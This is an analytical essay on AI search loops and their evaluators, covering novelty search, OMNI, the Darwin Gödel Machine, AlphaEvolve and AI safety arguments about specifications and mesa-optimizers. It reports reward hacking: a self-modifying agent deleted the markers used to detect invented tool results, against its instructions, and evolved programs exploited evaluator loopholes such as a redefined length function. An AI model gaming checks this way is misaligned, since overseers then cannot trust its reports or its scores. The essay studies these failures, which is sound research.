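These tests put little search pressure on the video models, because the researchers compared a handful of policies that had not trained inside them. A loop that selected among thousands of policies by their scores in generated video would be more likely to pick one that scores well because of the model's errors. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a model tuned on familiar policies may misjudge one that reaches new situations or exploits an artefact. A team could guard against this by testing the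 finalists on a real robot. At 80 trials per policy, testing the best five would take 400 real trials, compared with 80,000 for 1,000 policies.

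## Search for novelty and interest instead of a fixed target

A search loop can fail even when its evaluator measures progress correctly, because the highest-scoring candidates may not be the ones that lead to a solution. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. The person has to push their fingers further in to free them, but a score based on the distance between the fingers would reject that push. Lehman and Stanley call it deception when a score leads the search away from its goal in this way. The push is a stepping stone, an intermediate result that the search needs even though it scores badly.

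### Mazes with dead ends near the exit

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm varied the networks without any language model. One version favoured the robots that finished closest to the exit, measured in a straight line. The other, called novelty search, favoured robots that finished where few others had. It scored a finishing point x by its average difference from the k nearest finishing points:

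ρ(x) = [d(x, μ₁) + … + d(x, μₖ)] / k,

where d is the squared distance and the points μ come from the current robots and an archive of earlier novel ones. With k = 3, a robot that finishes 1, 2 and 2 units from its neighbours scores 3, while one that finishes 10, 20 and 20 units away scores 300. The location of the exit plays no part in this score, and the program checks it only to know when to stop.

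They ran each method 40 times on each of two mazes:

| Robots selected by | Easier maze solved | Average robots tested | Harder maze solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 |

In the harder maze, scoring robots by their closeness to the exit worked no better than chance. Robots ended up in dead ends near the exit, and the real route first led away from it. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) later reported a similar result in an even more deceptive maze. Novelty search solved that maze in 48 of 100 runs, while search using the ordinary score never solved it.

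Closeness to the exit is a form of partial credit, so these results show that partial credit can hinder a search. V-JEPA 2's planner had a milder version of this problem when it had to fetch a cup.

### Why novelty alone is not enough

Lehman and Stanley then removed two outer walls from the harder maze, so that robots could wander into empty space. Novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and search guided by the ordinary score succeeded in 2. Outside the maze, a robot could reach a new place just by heading in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about walls or corridors.

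Novelty search can still work when the number of possible behaviours is large. In the closed maze, it did about as well when the researchers compared 200 points along each robot's route instead of only the last one. It has trouble when candidates can be new without being more capable, as computer programs easily can. A program that prints 1 differs from one that prints 2, and a loop could keep collecting such programs forever.

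Language models can also produce novelty without quality. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) compared agents with people in machine-learning competitions. GPT-5 explored more novel solutions than medal-winning humans did, but only 21.25% of its runs reached medal level. Among the human medalists, gold winners had the most novel solutions and bronze winners the least novel.

MAP-Elites, which influenced AlphaEvolve's database, rewards both quality and variety. However, someone has to choose the kinds of candidate it keeps. Another option is to ask a judge which new candidates are worth pursuing.

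### OMNI: a language model as the judge of interest

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used a language model as this judge, to help decide which tasks from a large collection a reinforcement learning agent should practise next. One existing rule favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. If the rate stays at zero, the task is probably too hard, and if it stays near 100%, there is little left to learn. But an agent that can collect one piece of wood can also make progress at collecting two, then three, so under this rule it can waste much of its training on such variations.

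OMNI adds a second filter by telling the language model which tasks the agent already does well and asking which of the remaining tasks people would find interesting. It then multiplies the practice weight of each boring task by 0.001. If 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones started with equal weights, the interesting tasks' share of practice would rise from 14% to 99%.

The researchers used those numbers of tasks in Crafter, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft, and added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. They also tested OMNI on 1,364 tasks in BabyAI, a simple grid world, and in a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks. In the kitchen, GPT-4 invented the tasks and specified in code how to check whether the agent had completed them. The table gives the median number of tasks learned in ten runs:

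| | Random choice | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Simulated kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

A task counted as learned once the success rate reached 20% in the first two settings and 60% in the kitchen. In Crafter, OMNI's agent even learned more of the boring tasks, although it rarely practised them.

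These gains are large, but they give little evidence of whether the model can judge which tasks are interesting. The researchers had decided in advance which Crafter tasks were boring, and the model mostly had to recognise repetitions, combinations and synonyms. In the kitchen, the other two methods picked tasks at random, and these were usually too hard, so GPT-4 may have helped mainly by suggesting feasible ones.

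Zhang and colleagues also expect any such judge to fail if a system optimises against it, because a task generator trained to produce tasks the judge rates as interesting could learn to exploit its preferences. They suggest updating the judge with new human ratings. In Crafter, the model only sorted a fixed list, so the search put little pressure on its judgement. A later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), gives the generator much more freedom by letting it write new environments in code. Its judge compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive, which should catch plain repetition but may not catch a trivial task with an unusual description.

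### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jenny Zhang, who led OMNI, also led *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which applies open-ended search to AI agents themselves. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* replaces them with tests on programming benchmarks.

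The system begins with one coding agent, a Python program that gives a language model two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The model itself never changes. Each round goes as follows:

1. The loop picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads a record of the parent failing at a task and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to add this improvement.
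4. The loop tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

An agent that solves a share a of its tasks and already has n working children is picked with a probability proportional to

1 / [(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) · (1 + n)].

An agent that solves 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solves 30% and has none gets 0.12. The loop is therefore slightly more likely to try the weaker agent, which may lead to better agents later.

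After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the tasks used in the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The best agent could view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file. The loop had also built a smaller search loop into the agent, which made several attempts at a task and had a model choose among them.

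The researchers compared the full system with three reduced versions:

| | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Archive kept, but always the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, one bad edit weakened every later agent, and the system made almost no progress. The archive let it recover from such edits, and two agents in the line that led to the winner on SWE-bench scored below their parents. Self-modification mattered less than the archive, since the original agent's edits alone produced 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench.

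All versions ran for 80 rounds, but their costs differed. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions without an archive and without self-modification cost about $10,000 each. Spending more on those two might have narrowed the gap, although the gains of the version without self-modification had already tapered off.

For $22,000, the system roughly matched human engineers. The best open-source agent that the SWE-bench team had checked, which used the same model, solved 51% of the same 200 tasks. Some of the improvements also worked with other models. The agent evolved on SWE-bench raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%, but the agent evolved on Polyglot raised the same model's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. The Polyglot agent may therefore have corrected weaknesses mostly specific to the model used in the search.

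### An agent that removed the evidence

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the loop to reduce false reports of tool use. In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes claimed to have run a test and made up the results, without calling any tool. The agent's code inserted markers into the record whenever the agent used a tool. If the model copied those markers into its own text, the evaluator counted a false report.

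One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by making honest improvements. Another, agent 114, scored 2.0 after two modifications in its lineage. It had deleted the code that inserted the markers used to detect invented results, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. The evaluator then found no copied markers, but the model could still invent results. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that cheating was more common when agents could see it.

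This was an ordinary evaluator exploit. The archive makes the search more open-ended, but the Darwin Gödel Machine still measures progress with a score that people chose.

### Successors in 2026

The most direct successor, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), lets the system change how it improves itself. In the original, people wrote the procedure that turned a failure into a proposed improvement. *Hyperagents* made that procedure part of the code that agents can edit, and tested the system on tasks outside programming as well. When predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, its best agents typically reached 71% accuracy on new papers, compared with 63% for an existing AI reviewer. The agents also added a memory of past attempts and software to track which changes had helped.

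These additions seemed useful in a new field. The researchers took improvement procedures evolved on paper reviewing and robot training, and used them to build graders for olympiad mathematics. After 50 rounds, these graders typically scored 0.63, while graders built by the original procedure scored zero. But the initial grader had scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. When the system could keep modifying itself for 200 rounds, it reached 0.61 from a fresh start and 0.64 from the transferred version, a difference that could be due to chance. Starting from a good human-written grader, the system raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

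Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The tasks and tests stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

Other successors are limited to programming. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants perform, because a high-scoring agent doesn't always produce better ones. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share their experience, and *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) presents another variant for coding agents. There appears to be no published evidence that any of these systems can keep making discoveries without a benchmark chosen by people.

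Some systems described as open-ended also depend on a fixed score. *ExpEvolve* (2026) explores more widely when its best score stops rising, but only until the score improves. In *Large Discovery Models* (2026), a language model repeatedly edited the training code of a small model to reduce its prediction error. After three breakthroughs, it ran about 500 more experiments with little gain, finishing at an error of 0.956. Another version, which also used a statistical model to estimate where improvements were likely, reached 0.934. So a language model may run out of useful ideas even when it has a clear number to improve.

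### A wider search or a weaker check

Advocates of open-ended search argue that nobody can list the stepping stones to an ambitious goal in advance. For example, people on the website Picbreeder bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. When researchers later made some of those images explicit targets, the algorithm that had originally produced them could not find them again. Scientists also change their questions as they work, but the survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) argues that most current methods wrongly treat science as a fixed problem with a fixed set of possible answers.

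Critics can reply that this only moves the difficulty to the judge of interest. No test can show that a model was wrong to call a theorem interesting in the way that one failing input shows that a test suite was wrong to accept a program. Mathematicians may need years to find out whether the theorem leads anywhere. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) proposes using a system's past progress to predict which directions will be fruitful, but says that generating problems that lead to continued progress "remains an open problem".

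People can at least compare a model's choices with their own. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) did this with theorems that mathematicians had selected, and found that a language model's judgement and simple computable features complemented each other. It also notes that earlier exploring agents relied on a model's judgement of what is interesting without this comparison. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) replaced Picbreeder's users with models that understand images. The models found novel images, but their collection clearly differed in character from the one people had made.

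Models may also lose variety when they work without people. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) studied 15 long runs in which language models interacted without a set goal. The models' ideas soon narrowed to a small range close to where they had started, though their wording kept changing. Reddit discussions on the same topics stayed more varied. A judge that mainly compared wording would not have detected this loss of variety.

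The strongest results so far support keeping a target but not requiring every step to raise the score. The Darwin Gödel Machine used its benchmark this way, which was enough to get past some bad intermediate versions, and people could still check the final agent. This approach doesn't help when nobody knows what the benchmark should be. A judge of what is interesting would be most useful in that case, but also hardest to test.

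### No stated direction

Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could "amplify misalignment over successive generations" and make an agent's code too complicated for people to understand. They ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits, kept a record of every change and found no harmful behaviour. *Hyperagents* adds that such systems could eventually change faster than people can review them. The researchers kept the evaluation fixed partly for safety, but they describe letting the system change its own tasks and evaluation as a promising next step.

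That step would make the search more open, but it would also remove the fixed target, which is the main thing people can check the search against. A measure of novelty could score a new way to hide software faults as highly as a new way to find them. A model that judges interest might rate one higher, but only because of what it absorbed in training, and nobody has stated what a search guided by it should aim for. The researchers could call agent 114's change cheating because they had asked for fewer false reports and could see that the problem remained. If they had asked only for something new and interesting, deleting the markers might have counted as a success.

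## The evaluator as a written goal that people can inspect

A search loop with a fixed evaluator has a goal that someone wrote down before the run began. In AlphaEvolve, the goal is a Python function that scores each candidate and that the system cannot modify. Some safety researchers favour such designs because people can read, test and change the goal. But people first have to know what they want well enough to write it down, and mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve often found that they didn't.

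### Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments

For *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues gave 11 mathematicians from American and European universities access to AlphaEvolve for three months. The mathematicians chose their own research problems and ran more than 2,300 experiments, and several published papers on what they found. Participants could describe a problem in ordinary language, and an AI assistant then drafted a fuller description, a starting program and an evaluation function.

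Most participants began with a brief description because they expected to correct it later. One thought it would be easier to see what the assistant guessed than to work out the details in advance. Another did a series of short runs on a single problem, changing the set-up after each, before starting runs that lasted days. Bäuerle and colleagues call this "intentmaking", because people work out their goal by watching what the system does with earlier versions of it.

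In one case, a participant wanted to cut every edge of a figure with as few hyperplanes (flat slices in many dimensions) as possible. The search stalled because the score gave no credit for coming close. The participant suggested counting the edges cut, but warned that cutting 99% of them was a very different problem from cutting them all. A member of the team proposed a high penalty for each missed edge. If the penalty is too low, an incomplete solution can beat a complete one. Suppose the score is the number of hyperplanes plus the penalties, and lower is better. With a penalty of 0.01 per missed edge, five hyperplanes that miss 20 edges score 5.2 and beat a complete solution with six. With a penalty of 0.1, they score 7 and lose to the complete solution, but they still beat five hyperplanes that miss 50 edges, which score 10.

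*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026), one of the papers that came out of the study, describes a similar experience. Bérczi used AlphaEvolve to search for a way to rank singularities, the points where a shape is not smooth, so that the rank falls as a standard procedure simplifies them. The most time-consuming part was deciding exactly when the rank had to fall and how long it could stay level.

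### What the checks caught and missed

One participant's search produced a program that defined a new type of list and redefined how its length was calculated. If an evaluator counts the points in a solution with Python's built-in length function, a candidate could return 20 points in such a list and have them counted as a million. The evaluator's code is unchanged, but the candidate determines part of what that code does. Copying the points into an ordinary list before counting them would prevent this.

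A full run can take days and thousands of model calls, so participants first tested the starting program and evaluator in a sandbox, where they could see the scores and pictures of the results. An AI critic also checked the set-up for exploits that the AlphaEvolve team had seen before. Bäuerle and colleagues report that the critic was effective at spotting common exploits, but they give no counts and say the evidence for their tools is limited. New exploits still often appeared during the runs, and one participant said that often, when a search seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating".

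Participants rarely read the evolved programs, which could be more than 1,000 lines long. They judged a run mainly by its score chart, its constructions and pictures of them. Some also relied on the AI assistant that helped set up the search to write the evaluator's code, so the assistant could change the search's goal even though the search itself could not. One participant said they would never have got anywhere without this help with the code. Another complained that asking the assistant to update one function sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code.

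### The safety case

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that very capable AI could take the form of many separate services instead of a single agent with lasting goals. The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. A search loop can fit this description well. Georgiev and colleagues point out that each evaluation in AlphaEvolve has a fixed time limit, so evaluation compute grows in proportion to the number of model calls. Limiting the calls therefore also limits the rest of the search.

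In Drexler's view, people can control such a system without understanding its inner workings, because they decide what information and resources it gets and what it is scored on. He also argues that stronger optimisation can make a system safer. An AI component that has to do one task with few resources will have none to spare for thinking about world domination, just as a race car has no room for a busload of passengers.

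That argument applies better to the programs a loop selects than to the model that writes them. A short FunSearch priority function can do little except rank points. But the generator is usually a general-purpose language model, and the loop doesn't remove its other abilities. Drexler replies to a version of this worry by arguing that a system can have broad knowledge and still work on a narrow task.

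In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a three-part design meant to give stronger assurance than tests can. A specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, a world model predicts the effects of the AI system's outputs, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability of a violation. A proof checker such as Lean meets their standard for a verifier, but an ordinary test suite falls well short.

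The guarantee can hold even if nobody understands the AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model may be easier to understand than a system that acts well in that world, much as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. An explicit specification would also let regulators and the public challenge the assumptions behind a system before anyone uses it.

Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, because the pressure to optimise then ends. Most search loops have no such end point. When a user asks AlphaEvolve for as many touching spheres as possible, only the budget stops the search. If the user asked for 593 spheres instead, the search could stop at the first valid arrangement, before further search had a chance to find flaws in the evaluator.

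### Goals that are easy to read and hard to foresee

A short, clear goal can still lead to disaster. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. Its owner wants to rescue their mother from a burning building and tells the device to favour outcomes in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the owner rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck.

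The Outcome Pump has no mind and no hidden motive, and anyone could understand its goal. But its owner cares about many things besides distance and cannot list every outcome to exclude. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes everything the person making it would take into account.

People can inspect a search loop's result before anyone acts on it, which works as a safeguard when the result is easy to understand. The owner would immediately reject a written plan to blow up the building. But a program can be readable and still hard to understand. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) examined packing rules that language models had evolved. One rule was fairly easy to interpret, but interpreting another took scheduling expertise and several rounds of experiments. The second rule's behaviour changed at a threshold of 21, a number that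 is not apparent anywhere in its code.

AI systems could also help people find faults in a goal. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having them criticise specifications and generate cases where two versions disagree. For the burning building, a useful case would have the mother far away but dead. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky says that the essay was never meant to show that an AI could not understand or predict human values, so an AI critic might well notice such a case. But people would then rely partly on the critic's judgement, which they can't read the way they can read the evaluator.

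### Evaluators that nobody can read

The argument from readability is much weaker when the evaluator is a neural network. People can print all the numbers in a reward model without learning what it rewards. Dalrymple and colleagues call this a serious problem. They add that most kinds of data about people's choices fit more than one set of preferences, so even unlimited data would not always show which set is right.

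Goals in ordinary language are only a partial answer. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that agents built around language models are easier to align because they store their goals as text that people can read. But the model still has to interpret that text. A Python evaluator that adds up 26 radii follows the same rules whichever model wrote the candidate, whereas a model judging whether a plan is "helpful" relies on its own interpretation of the word.

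Learned world models raise a similar problem. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone do not make such a model safe, because errors can also enter through its observations, its memory, or how the system scores and carries out plans. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version that software can analyse formally. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write world models as programs, which experts could then audit. They expect accuracy to be one of the main difficulties, and think it may be impossible for a model of human behaviour to be both highly accurate and easy to understand.

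### What the score leaves to the model

An evaluator selects only for what it measures. Suppose 50 programs pass every test and run equally fast, but three of them contain a security hole. All 50 get the same score, so the chance that the loop chooses a faulty one depends on what the model tends to write and how the loop breaks ties. The model's tendencies also affect how often a loop finds exploits, as the two GPT models in the circle-packing test with an AI reviewer showed.

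Dalrymple and colleagues would put more of these requirements into the specification. When software translates code from one language to another, they would require a proof that the new program does the same job as the original and contains none of the security flaws on a list. The program's origin would then matter much less, but only for those flaws. A commenter on the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper raises the related issue of attacks on the model inside an agent, and recalls that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had worried about such attacks in a similar design and had proposed resource-intensive defences.

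Running candidates in isolation offers some protection against a model's unwanted tendencies. A candidate with no network access, limited memory and a 30-second time limit can do little harm during the search, but it can still do harm later if someone installs it elsewhere.

### Programs with aims of their own

A loop may also select a program that optimizes for a different objective from the evaluator's. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because the designer, not the cap, did the searching.

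When a training process produces a model that is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call the process the base optimizer and the model a mesa-optimizer. The two can have different objectives. If every door in the training mazes is red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors may learn to look for red things. Such an agent scores perfectly in training, but in a maze with blue doors it may head for some other red object.

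AlphaEvolve already evolves programs that search. The program behind the 48-multiplication method minimised its own measure of error, whereas the evaluator counted multiplications. This difference was harmless, and even useful, because the evaluator checked the finished method and people could read the program's objective in its code. Hubinger and colleagues worry about search that nobody asked for, especially inside a neural network, where the objective may be very hard to find. This case differs somewhat, because the researchers had started AlphaEvolve's search from an optimiser.

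They use a simple model to explain when this might happen. It measures optimisation in bits, with each bit halving the number of options. A base optimizer has P bits to spend across N different tasks, and it costs f(x) bits to produce a program that can do x bits of searching for itself. Each task then receives

(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose it takes 10 bits to produce each bit of built-in search. Using those 10 bits to tune five tasks directly would give each task two bits, so direct tuning is better. If there were 100 tasks, each would get only 0.1 bits from direct tuning, and built-in search would be much better.

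By this argument, a loop that works on one packing problem is unlikely to produce a program with an unplanned search inside it, but a loop that selects a controller for a household robot to use in thousands of different homes is much more likely to. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest restricting the range of tasks. They also expect a preference for short programs to favour built-in search, because a general search method can be shorter than a long list of specific responses. They expect a penalty on running time to discourage it. FunSearch applied mild forms of both pressures by favouring shorter programs and setting a time limit.

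### Where the agency lies

A search loop as a whole meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer because it searches through candidates and contains an explicit objective, the evaluator. The evaluator only returns scores. The model proposes candidates, and in a simple loop it can do so without information about earlier calls or the search's progress.

Replacing one part of a search loop at a time helps show which part holds the goal. FunSearch still looked for the same mathematical objects when it used a different model, though it did slightly worse. It looked for bin-packing rules instead when it was given a different problem and evaluator. In such loops, the evaluator defines the goal, the loop keeps the search going, and the model supplies much of the skill.

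This division is less clear when the generator is an agent that plans, runs code and reads the results before submitting a proposal. It may pursue its own subgoals while preparing the proposal, and the evaluator receives only what the agent submits.

Unlike the rest of the system, the person who writes the evaluator can decide that a high score is not what they wanted. Participants in Bäuerle and colleagues' study did this repeatedly, stopping a run, closing a loophole and starting again. But their aims were not fully formed beforehand, so the search also influenced what they asked for next.

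If people can set a system's goal, malicious people can set it too. Kirk-Giannini discusses Yum's objection that making AI systems easier to align could do more harm than good for this reason. Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns but replies that the original argument was about the risk of humans losing control of AI. Drexler also lists misuse among the risks of AI services. If the evaluator is readable, other people can at least see a malicious goal in it, provided the person who wrote it gives them access.

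### A matrix algorithm and an action in the world

Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two kinds of optimisation. Selection tries candidates and keeps the best, while control steers a single course of events. *Control vs Selection* illustrates control with a heat-seeking missile, which keeps turning towards its target but can't return to its starting point after a wrong turn. It illustrates selection with an imaginary device that could teleport someone to any point and back until they found the target.

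The search for a matrix algorithm is pure selection. The evaluator can check a candidate exactly without a world model, because the algorithm's correctness doesn't depend on anything outside the computer. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that in such cases, a result accepted by a reliable evaluator has strong evidence behind it, but that relying on evaluators works only in fields that have them.

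Google's rule for assigning jobs to machines is an intermediate case. AlphaEvolve selected it in a simulator, but the rule then affected real jobs. The rule's score measured efficiency. Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a specification for managing a data centre also includes business agreements, legal limits on computing and protection against intruders. A rule that only ranks machines may not need all of these, but a system with wider control would.

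A web agent that chooses its next click by predicting the results combines selection, in deciding what to click, with control, in acting on the website. Its evaluator has to predict correctly how the website will respond and what the user would object to, and a mistake may do harm before anyone can reread or change the goal.

Stopping the search also gives less protection once its output is in use. Google's scheduling rule, for example, stayed in use long after the search that found it had ended. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system only for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. Suppose a system's actions are proven safe according to a world model that has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step. The system is then at least 90% likely to stay within its specification for 100 steps, but that minimum probability falls to 37% for 1,000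 steps.

They also recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is wrong. But switching the system off may not be safe. A self-driving car that loses its controller on a motorway is still moving, so it needs a simpler backup that can bring it to a stop.
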